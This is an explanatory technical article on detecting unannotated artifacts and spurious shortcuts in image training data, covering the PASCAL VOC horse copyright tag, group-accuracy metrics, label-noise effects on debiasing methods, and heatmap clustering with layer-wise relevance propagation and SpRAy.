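# Finding unannotated artifacts and spurious shortcuts in training data

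## Artifacts, spurious correlations and shortcuts

An image classifier trained on labelled pictures can learn any pattern that goes along with a class, including patterns that have nothing to do with the object in the picture. In the best-known case, about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering twenty kinds of object, carry a photographer's copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. Nobody had recorded this. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, came across the tag while comparing a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of texture and separates the summaries with a linear boundary. The network's decisions relied on the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's relied mostly on the tag.

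Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, followed this up by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". The benchmark scores had not revealed this reliance on the tag, because the two systems had similar average precision on horses, at 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it.

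### The terms

The copyright tag is an artifact, a feature that comes from how people collected or processed the data and is not part of the task. It was unannotated because the dataset's labels did not record which pictures had it. The tag's link to the class "horse" is a spurious correlation, a statistical association between a feature and a class label that need not hold outside the dataset. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on such a correlation. Many researchers call relying on a shortcut Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading its questioners' faces.

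The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a spurious correlation as any correlation, even a perfect one, between the target and an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. What counts as spurious therefore depends on what someone wants the model to do. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, whereas a signature that appears only on waterbird photographs comes from how the photographs were collected. Only the signature is an artifact in the sense used here. The Fisher vector classifier also relied on a correlation that exists in the world when it recognised boats by the water underneath them.

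The evidence about the tag came from heatmaps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. Each part's score is called its relevance. Both horse studies used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and passes it backwards through the model. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. In the basic version, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

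Each layer of a network produces a list of activations for a sample, called the sample's latent representation at that layer. A concept is a feature that people can name and that the model represents internally, such as "copyright tag". Researchers often model a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, here called a concept vector (concept activation vector, or CAV, in the literature). In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compute a bias score for each sample by projecting its activations *a* onto the concept vector *h* of an artifact. A high score, given by the dot product *h·a*, suggests that the artifact is present.

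### Kinds of artifact

A copyright tag is an easy artifact to deal with because it sits in one place and covers nothing important. Medical images have harder ones, and Pahde and colleagues begin with local objects such as rulers and band-aids. In the ISIC2019 collection of skin photographs, colourful band-aids tend to appear near benign lesions and rulers near malignant ones. Other artifacts have no specific location. For example, a different scanner may shift the brightness or colour of the whole image, so there is no particular region for a heatmap to highlight.

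Some artifacts overlap the real signal. If ink runs across a mole, painting over the ink also removes part of the mole. A related problem, entanglement, occurs inside the model when the representations of an artifact and a valid feature share activations. Pahde and colleagues give the example of melanoma detection, where the colour patterns that indicate a lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone, so suppressing one can damage the other. Some artifacts, such as a dermatologist's skin marker, also have medical meaning even though they do not cause the disease.

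### Groups, and what overall accuracy hides

To measure reliance on an artifact, researchers group samples by class and by whether the artifact is present. Two classes and one artifact therefore make four groups. Suppose 1,000 images fall into them as follows.

| | Artifact absent | Artifact present |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 490 | 10 |
| Class B | 10 | 490 |

A classifier that uses only the artifact, predicting B whenever it is present, gets 980 images right, or 98%. Its average group accuracy, the mean across the four groups, is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%. Its worst group accuracy, the lowest of the four, is 0%. All twenty of its mistakes are conflicting samples, in which the artifact points to one class and the true label is another. A second classifier that used the real feature and had 90% accuracy in every group would score 90% on all three measures. Someone choosing by overall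 accuracy would therefore pick the first classifier, even though it gets every conflicting sample wrong.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) built datasets with these proportions. They trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on 800 images and kept the version that did best on the other 200, the validation set. Their simplest dataset, Squares, contains synthetic images of a small red square on a plain background. The class depends on whether the square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background is the spurious feature. The network reached 97.5% accuracy on the validation set. On a separate test set with 400 images in each group, its accuracy averaged 51.1% across groups and was 1.8% on the worst group.

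Only four of the 200 validation images were conflicting samples, which could reveal the shortcut. The network's 97.5% accuracy on the validation set means it made five mistakes, and its average group accuracy of 49.7% is possible only if it got all four conflicting samples wrong. On the training images it scored 100% in every group because it had memorised the sixteen conflicting samples there.

The study uses four more datasets. In CelebA Smiling, the task is to classify whether a celebrity is smiling. The researchers added a watermark to every photograph and made it more opaque in most of the smiling ones. CelebA Blond draws on the same collection, but the task is to classify hair colour, and gender is the spurious feature. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases from two hospitals. Images from one hospital are pinker, and those from the other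 are more purple. Follicles contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the model must classify as primordial or growing. The number of cell layers determines the class, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Gender and follicle size are not strictly artifacts, but a model can exploit them in the same way.

Every dataset except Follicles comes in two versions. The symmetric version has the 49/1/1/49 percent split of the example above. In the asymmetric version, the spurious feature takes each of its two values in half of class A, but one value occurs in only 2% of class B, which gives groups of 25, 25, 49 and 1 percent. A classifier that used only the spurious feature would then be 74% accurate. A rule that predicts A whenever the value that is rare in class B appears, and otherwise uses the real feature, scores 99% overall, 75% on group average and 0% on the worst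 group. Follicles was too small to resample, so it keeps its natural imbalance of 776 small and 155 large primordial follicles, and 117 small and 459 large growing ones.

These are the accuracies before any correction, in percent.

| Dataset and version | Validation, overall | Test, group average | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 92.0 | 68.1 | 12.0 |
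| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 94.0 | 51.3 | 7.3 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 77.5 | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 92.0 | 72.7 | 38.2 |
| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 89.0 | 76.2 | 40.6 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 99.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 88.5 | 75.4 | 42.1 |
| Follicles | 89.3 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

Camelyon17 is the most worrying row because its symmetric version has the highest validation accuracy of all, yet the model does barely better than chance on balanced data. CelebA Blond suffers less, which Delzer and Bender attribute to gender being a complex visual feature that a network has to assemble from cues such as beards, hairstyles and make-up. Their setting is deliberately harsh. The smallest groups have only two validation images each, so a group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%, which makes it a poor guide for choosing between models.

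### Why a held-out test set misses the shortcut

The usual safeguard is to split a collection at random, train on one part and test on the other. But a random split makes the two parts alike, including in their artifacts. If a fifth of the horse pictures in the training part have a tag, roughly a fifth of those in the test part will too.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. Test images from the same source can't show which rule a model has learned. A simple fully connected network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when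 the researchers moved the shapes. A pneumonia detector for chest X-rays failed in a similar way. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate, so it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

Exposing a shortcut therefore requires either data in which the link between the artifact and the target is broken, or labels that identify the samples with the artifact. When an artifact is unannotated, developers have neither, and they don't know which link to break.

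### Why networks tend to learn the simple feature

A model may take the shortcut even when the real feature is also there to learn. Researchers usually attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules before complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by stacking two pictures into one. A handwritten 0 always came with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to get every answer right. The networks used only the digit. Scrambling the photographs had essentially no effect on accuracy, while scrambling the digits reduced it to chance. In related synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones.

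It is still unclear how general the extreme form is. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph task and finds networks that do use the photographs, through a method based on the networks' spectral dynamics.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves, for one small case, that a two-layer network learns a shortcut while the real feature stays suppressed. Each input has *d* coordinates, each +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third coordinate agrees with the label in most samples. The network's weight on this third coordinate grows exponentially at the start of training. The network soon classifies the majority of samples with confidence, so those samples contribute little to further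 learning, and the real feature stays suppressed. As *d* grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the samples where the third coordinate conflicts with the label, even with enough data to learn the real rule had the third coordinate been absent. The theorem requires the share of conflicting samples to shrink towards zero. When the share stays fixed, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real feature as well, without forgetting the spurious one.

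Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. They score a rule by its total length in bits, *L* + *N* × *D*, where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of samples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. More data can therefore help, but a complex rule is preferred to a simpler one only once *N* is large enough for the bits it saves on the labels to exceed the extra bits in its description. In the 490/10/10/490 example, relying on the artifact adds about 0.14 bits per label, or 141 bits over 1,000 images. To be preferred, the real rule would have to take less than 141 bits more to describe than the artifact, which is very little for something like the shape of a horse.

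On this account, extra data helps because it includes samples that conflict with the spurious correlation. If the correlation is perfect, relying on the artifact carries no penalty, and no amount of data will stop a model from using it. Marty and colleagues also predict that a very large dataset makes it worthwhile to learn complicated spurious cues, such as a long list of different watermarks. Neural networks are not ideal compressors, but in experiments with coloured and watermarked digits, they chose features in the predicted order.

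### From finding an artifact to removing its influence

Work on unannotated artifacts follows a common sequence. Developers first look for candidates, such as a group of similar heatmaps or a slice, which is a subset of samples that have something in common and on which the model does unusually badly. Domain experts then review the candidates, since unusual model behaviour can also be valid but rare. The next step is to label the other samples that have the artifact. The developers can then attempt unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that the chosen concept no longer influences its predictions. Finally, they test the model again on each group. Pahde and colleagues' Reveal2Revise framework repeats much the same steps in a loop, because a corrected model may still rely on another undiscovered artifact.

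## Why annotation misses artifacts and why they look like errors

Annotators usually answer one question per image, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Nobody asks them about tubes, scanner models or writing on the film, so even visible artifacts go unrecorded. An artifact often appears later as an apparent error, when the model gets an image wrong or an artifact detector flags an image that has no artifact label. Wrong class labels and rare but valid cases look much the same, and developers need to distinguish all three because they require different responses.

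### What the labels leave out

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for classes that contain unrecognised subsets. A "lung cancer" label, for instance, covers both solid and subsolid tumours. An artifact can also split a class. The paper's main example comes from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for fourteen conditions. One of these is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a chest drain.

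The CXR14 labels record the pneumothorax but not the chest drain used to treat it. When a radiologist labelled the drains in the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. A standard network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. The network therefore did worse on the untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

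Giving annotators a longer list of things to label is a limited remedy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that the list can include only what its author has thought of, and that labelling every possible subset may be impossible in practice. A new treatment can also introduce a new visual artifact and make the list out of date.

Hospital records capture only some of what annotation misses. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the metadata available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that checking performance by recorded attributes cannot reveal differences in the image signal that clinical logs don't record. Some of these differences are so subtle that an annotator could miss them even when looking directly at the image.

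Existing artifact labels are incomplete too. Pahde and colleagues looked at the images with the highest bias scores among those without a ruler label in ISIC2019, or without a pacemaker label in the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, and found rulers and pacemakers that the annotators had missed. Annotators may also skip findings that seem unimportant. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal", a radiologist's review showed that 92% of fractures had been labeled "abnormal", but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists tend to leave out findings that don't matter clinically. Annotators may skip rulers for the same reason, since rulers matter even less.

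### Mistakes on conflicting samples

Error auditing, in which a person reviews a model's mistakes for patterns, revealed the chest-drain shortcut. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network had missed had no drain. These are conflicting samples, because the missing drain points to "no pneumothorax" while the true label is "pneumothorax". Since the images that exposed the artifact did not contain it, an auditor who searched them for a suspicious object would find nothing. The auditor has to compare them with the correctly classified images to see what they lack. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that an audit depends on the auditor recognising the pattern, and that rare subsets are easy to miss.

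A network may also make no training mistakes because it has memorised the training set, as happened on Squares. Delzer and Bender report perfect training accuracy in every group for seven of their nine dataset versions. The exceptions were Follicles and the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, where the network got only one of the eight images in its worst training group right. An audit of training mistakes would have found the watermark problem there but nothing on Squares.

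If an artifact correlates perfectly with the label, a model that relies on it makes no mistakes on held-out data either. Suppose every photograph of a melanoma contains a ruler and no photograph of a benign mole does. A classifier that only looks for rulers will score 100% on the training, validation and test sets, because none of them contains a counterexample. Its first error comes after deployment, when a clinic photographs a benign mole next to a ruler or a melanoma without one.

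Delzer and Bender describe a milder case, in which the artifact appears in some samples of class A and never in class B. Samples without the artifact still force the model to learn something about the task, but no sample contradicts the rule that the artifact means class A. The rule fails only when new data contain a class B sample with the artifact. Error auditing cannot find the artifact in either case, because relying on it causes no mistakes in the existing data. Heatmaps do not require mistakes, which is one reason they could expose the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

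### Real artifacts that count as false positives

Incomplete labels also distort the evaluation of artifact detectors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images contain a ruler, and annotators labeled 120 of them. A detector flags 200 images, of which 180 contain a ruler and 108 have a ruler label.

| | Ruler, annotated | Ruler, not annotated | No ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 108 | 72 | 20 | 200 |
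| Not flagged | 12 | 8 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged images that contain the artifact. Measured against the labels, it is 108/200, or 54%. The true figure is 180/200, or 90%, because 72 of the 92 apparent false positives contain rulers that the annotators missed. The other 20 are the detector's mistakes. Reviewing those 92 images by hand would raise the number of labelled rulers from 120 to 192, leaving eight unrecorded.

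Measured precision here is the true precision multiplied by the share of rulers that have a label (0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54), provided the detector finds annotated and unannotated rulers equally well. Ranking detectors by measured precision would therefore put a perfect detector, at 60%, below one that flagged exactly the 120 annotated images and missed the other 80 rulers, at 100%.

The size of the distortion depends on the metric. A perfect detector would rank all 200 images with rulers above the rest, in random order. Its measured AUC would still be 0.996, because the 80 unlabelled ruler images are a tiny part of the 9,880 images counted as negatives. Its average precision would be only about 0.6.

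Pahde and colleagues report both metrics. They know exactly which images contain the artifacts they inserted, but for real artifacts such as rulers and pacemakers they had to score against the existing labels. Average precision for the two kinds is therefore not directly comparable, and a low value for a real artifact may partly reflect missing labels. The paper shows examples of artifacts the labels missed but doesn't estimate how many there are, so nobody can correct the scores. A direct check is to inspect a random sample of the flagged but unlabelled images.

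### Wrong labels and rare but valid cases

Some apparent errors don't involve an artifact. If someone has labelled a photograph of a landbird "waterbird", a good model will correctly disagree with the label. Other samples have correct labels but are hard or unusual. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that caught 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of those in the cervical subclass. These groups were small, with 38 and 81 of the 643 fractures respectively.

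The right response depends on the cause. Developers should correct or remove a wrong label, and collect more examples of a rare valid case. They should keep a sample that conflicts with the shortcut and give it more weight, since it is the best evidence in the dataset against that shortcut. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, point out that standard remedies for shortcuts emphasise samples that are difficult to learn, while standard remedies for wrong labels suppress them.

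A dataset can contain both spurious correlations and wrong labels. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for spurious correlations, consists of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that even this benchmark contains wrong labels.

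### Methods that flag mistakes and high loss

Several methods search for conflicting samples automatically, using how difficult each sample is for the model. They usually measure this by the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the sample's label.

Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) needs only the training samples and their class labels to flag candidates. It trains a first model for a limited number of epochs, or passes through the data, and flags every training sample that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data with the flagged samples repeated many times. The first model has to stop training early because once it has memorised the data, it makes no mistakes to flag.

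Learning from Failure (Nam et al., 2020) trains a biased and a debiased model and weights each sample instead of flagging it. The weight is *L*b / (*L*b + *L*d), where *L*b and *L*d are the sample's losses under the biased and debiased models. A sample that conflicts with the bias and has losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75. An ordinary sample that is easy for the biased model, with losses of 0.1 and 0.3, gets 0.25.

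A weakness of Just Train Twice is that, in practice, developers choose the stopping point using a validation set with group labels, which don't exist for an unannotated artifact. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids this choice by using a fully trained model. The method blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. The reasoning is that a shared rule such as "water means waterbird" survives blurring, while a memorised exception depends on fine detail.

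In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%) are conflicting samples. The blur test flagged 462 images, 169 of them conflicting, for a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. Rebalancing the training data with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for true group labels. These results come from one dataset and one training run, without added label noise. By Kumar's reasoning, a memorised wrong label should be as fragile as a memorised conflicting sample, so the test would probably flag both.

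### How label noise misleads them

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh et al., 2022) measured the effect by randomly flipping a share of the training labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In CelebA, the task is again to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. END is the paper's own method.

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
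|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 |
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| CelebA, Just Train Twice | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
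| CelebA, END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

With 10% of labels wrong, Just Train Twice already did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds. A rough calculation shows why. If the first model classifies purely by background, the images flagged as its errors will be conflicting samples with correct labels and ordinary samples with wrong labels. At 10% noise, there are 216 such conflicting samples and about 455 such ordinary ones, so two thirds of the flagged images have wrong labels. At 20% noise, the numbers are 192 and 911. A conflicting sample with a wrong label isn't flagged at all, because that label agrees with the background.

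The second model then trains on many copies of these wrong labels. At 20% noise, its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 13.5%. Guessing would give 50% on this two-class task, so the model seems to have largely learned the labels backwards. The damage varies, however. Learning from Failure collapsed on CelebA but held steady on Waterbirds, where it had gained little to begin with.

Newer methods resist noise better, but some need information that is missing when the artifact is unannotated. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights samples with influence functions, which estimate how much a training sample affects the model's loss on other samples. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the reweighted data were wrong, but it needs a separate, good-quality dataset with group labels.

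Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, also starts from a validation set with group labels, and builds a reference set from it that favours the conflicting groups. It then matches the training distribution to this reference with the smallest possible total mismatch. For two samples of the same class, the mismatch is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network. The calculation gives each training sample a value *f*, which is high if adding weight to that sample would increase the total mismatch. The sample's training weight is proportional to exp(−*f*/*τ*), where *τ* controls how sharply the weights differ. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" looks unlike the reference waterbirds on land, so it gets little weight.

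On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, POTER reached 85.3% worst group accuracy, down from 90.9% without added noise. AFR, which gives more weight to high-loss samples, fell from 88.3% to 52.9%. Jo and colleagues also tested wrong labels that occur only in the conflicting groups. As the noise in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD, which corrects labels by comparing each sample with its neighbours, dropped from 88.1% to 7.5%. POTER still reached 78.3% at 60%. These are strong results for correcting a known spurious correlation, but POTER cannot discover the artifact, because someone must already have identified it and labelled it in the validation set.

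### Telling wrong labels from conflicting samples

Researchers often look for wrong labels by studying training dynamics, or how a model's response to each sample changes during training. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) records each sample's loss over many epochs and clusters the sequences into two categories, correctly and incorrectly labelled. A loss that stays high or fluctuates suggests a wrong label. With only two categories, the method could easily classify a conflicting sample that the model learns late as incorrectly labelled.

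Another score, AUM, is the model's output for the given label minus its highest output for any other class, averaged over training. A low value suggests a wrong label. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) finds that the scores of correct and deliberately corrupted samples overlap moderately under ordinary training.

Ahn and Yun tested several label-cleaning methods, including AUM, on data with conflicting samples. The methods removed nearly all of about 5,000 wrong labels but also threw out conflicting samples. When the researchers multiplied the loss of the conflicting samples by 50 during training, the same methods kept those samples and still removed the wrong labels. This weighting requires knowing which samples conflict, but the experiment shows that cleaning the labels first can remove evidence of a shortcut.

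Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, tried to separate different kinds of hard sample. They trained a network on half of a dataset until it got every sample right, continued training on the other half alone, and recorded when it forgot each sample from the first half. It forgot mislabelled samples quickly and rare ones slowly. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with 10% of the labels wrong, forgetting time identified the mislabelled samples with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for scores from ordinary training dynamics.

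Conflicting samples, however, behaved differently from other rare ones. When the network had to tell horses from airplanes, horses against the sky and airplanes on green backgrounds were among the first samples it forgot. This is probably because the second half of the data keeps reinforcing the background rule, which contradicts these samples just as it would contradict a wrong label. The AUC of 0.94 therefore measures how well forgetting separates wrong labels from correct ones in general, and gives little indication of how well it separates wrong labels from conflicting samples.

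Entropy looks more promising because it measures how uncertain the model's prediction is and ignores the label. Suppose a model gives a landbird on land a 98% probability of being a landbird. If the label wrongly says "waterbird", the loss is high, at 5.6 bits, but the entropy is only 0.14 bits. For a waterbird on land, the model's prediction might be split 60 to 40 between the classes, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. High entropy would then pick out the conflicting sample but not the mislabeled one. In Ahn and Yun's experiments, entropy separated conflicting samples from the rest whether or not their labels were correct, while the scores of Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure mixed them with mislabeled samples.

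END uses the same idea. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, the conflicting groups made up 5% of the dataset but up to 30% of the samples END selected. Most of the selected samples were still not conflicting. The method also fails if the model is confidently wrong about a conflicting sample, so Oh and colleagues add a penalty for overconfidence and a loss that discourages memorising wrong labels.

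*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses entropy for the opposite purpose, to find mislabelled images. In its experiments, which include skin photographs from the ISIC collection, entropy stayed high throughout training for mislabelled samples and fell steadily for correctly labelled ones. This is compatible with the findings of Oh and colleagues, who also expect entropy to rise for wrong labels once a network begins to memorise them. But together the two findings mean that a high-entropy sample can't be interpreted without knowing how the model was trained. *On Revisiting Entropy* also tracks whether the model's prediction agrees with the label. For mislabelled samples, the two mostly disagreed throughout training, while hard but correctly labelled samples tended to show a mixed pattern. A sample that conflicts with the shortcut may show either pattern, depending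 on how strongly the model relies on the shortcut.

Conversely, a search for wrong labels can turn up artifacts. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped 20% of the training labels and listed the ten training samples that pushed the model most towards a mistake on one medical scan. Only three had flipped labels, compared with the two expected by chance. The ten also included scans with odd patterns or artifacts.

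## Clustering heatmaps to find groups of samples

Heatmaps can expose a shortcut that causes no mistakes, but each heatmap covers only one sample. Most of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC have no copyright tag for a heatmap to highlight, so someone checking a handful could easily miss the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into clusters so that a person needs to look at only a few examples from each.

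### Computing the heatmaps

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, whose basic rule fits in one formula. Let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of unit *i* to the activation of unit *j* in the next layer, usually the activation of *i* times the weight of the connection. If unit *j* has relevance Rⱼ, then unit *i* receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The fraction is unit *i*'s share of the total flowing into *j*, and the outer sum adds up the relevance *i* receives from all the units it feeds. The shares for each *j* add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Because relevance is conserved, the scores in one region, such as the corner with the copyright tag, can be added up and read as that region's part of the output.

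The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with relevance 2 has two inputs that contribute 3 and −2.9. The contributions sum to 0.1, so the inputs receive relevances of 60 and −58. Several variants of the rule prevent this. One, described in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020), multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance. With γ = 1, the contributions count as 6 and −2.9, and the inputs receive about 3.9 and −1.9, which still add up to 2. Another variant adds a small number to the denominator, which absorbs a little relevance at each step, so conservation holds only approximately.

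### From heatmaps to clusters

The next step is to shrink the heatmaps, which speeds up the analysis and makes it more robust. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each heatmap into a 20-by-20 grid and added up the relevance in each cell. Grids of 5, 10 and 50 cells per side gave much the same results.

SpRAy then measures how similar each pair of heatmaps is. Delzer and Bender describe a version with a Gaussian kernel:

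sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are two heatmaps written as lists of numbers, ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between them, and σ controls how close they must be to count as similar. Identical heatmaps have a similarity of 1, which falls to 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The original study used a simpler rule that linked each heatmap to its nearest neighbours with a weight of 1.

The similarities form a matrix *S* with one row and one column per sample. It describes a graph, or network of points, in which similar heatmaps have strong links. Let *D* be the diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of *S*, and *I* the identity matrix. The normalised graph Laplacian is

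L = I − D⁻¹S

The eigenvalues of *L* show how many clusters there are. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which *Lu* = λ*u* for some non-zero vector *u*, called an eigenvector. If the graph falls into completely separate pieces, *L* has exactly one eigenvalue of 0 for each piece.

Suppose six heatmaps form a group of four and a group of two. The similarity is 1 between heatmaps in the same group, including between a heatmap and itself, and 0 between groups. The row sums of S are 4 for the first group and 2 for the second. Each of the first four rows of D⁻¹S is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 0), and each of the last two is (0, 0, 0, 0, ½, ½).

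Multiplying D⁻¹S by the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) returns the same vector, so *L* maps it to zero and its eigenvalue is 0. The same is true of (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying D⁻¹S by a vector whose entries sum to zero within each group, such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0), gives zero, so *L* leaves the vector unchanged and its eigenvalue is 1. The first group has three independent vectors of this kind and the second has one. The eigenvalues are therefore 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The jump after the second eigenvalue, known as the eigengap, indicates two clusters.

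Real groups overlap, which makes the gap harder to identify. If the similarity between the two groups is 0.1 instead of 0, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.21, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the largest jump still indicates two clusters. At a similarity of 0.5, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.70, so the largest jump comes after the first eigenvalue and suggests a single cluster.

The eigenvectors also provide a compact description of each heatmap. SpRAy places the first *k* eigenvectors side by side as columns, and row *i* of the resulting table gives *k* coordinates for heatmap *i*. In the example, the first four heatmaps are at (1, 0) and the other two are at (0, 1). A standard clustering algorithm such as k-means can then separate the two groups. Researchers often also draw a two-dimensional map with t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep similar samples close together. Finally, someone looks at the images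 and heatmaps in each cluster and judges whether the highlighted feature belongs to the task.

Researchers usually run this analysis on one class at a time. In a mixed collection, the clusters would mostly reflect the classes, with horses in one and boats in another. Within the horse class, the clusters can show different ways the model arrives at "horse". But this approach can miss an artifact that appears in every sample of a class, because the model may treat all the samples alike and the heatmaps then form a single cluster. Researchers should therefore still inspect some heatmaps when the eigenvalues suggest there is only one cluster.

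### What it found in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four ways of recognising a horse. One cluster of heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other equipment from riding events. The other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs, because the tag's position in the resized heatmap depends on the photograph's shape. The deep network's heatmaps for the same pictures formed one densely connected cluster. Clustering the photographs directly didn't isolate the tag either, since they grouped by scene and colour.

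The eigenvalues can also help decide which classes to look at first. A small second eigenvalue means that some of the heatmaps are almost detached from the rest. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked the twenty classes this way for the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats, which the classifier recognised by the water, came second. A comparison of the two models' scores on each class instead singled out birds, dogs and sheep, while horses, boats and aeroplanes looked unremarkable.

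The deep network did not rely on the copyright tag, but it did rely on the padding around aeroplane photographs. It needed square images, so the researchers had padded rectangular photographs by copying the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and one cluster of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the strips at the top and bottom. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected heatmaps from all twenty classes by hand. Changing the padding changed the network's output for aeroplanes. Inspecting the original photographs could not have revealed this artifact, because the padding was added later.

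The Fisher vector classifier also relied on plain background in the upper part of aeroplane pictures. This reliance was easier to see on the t-SNE map than in the eigenvalues.

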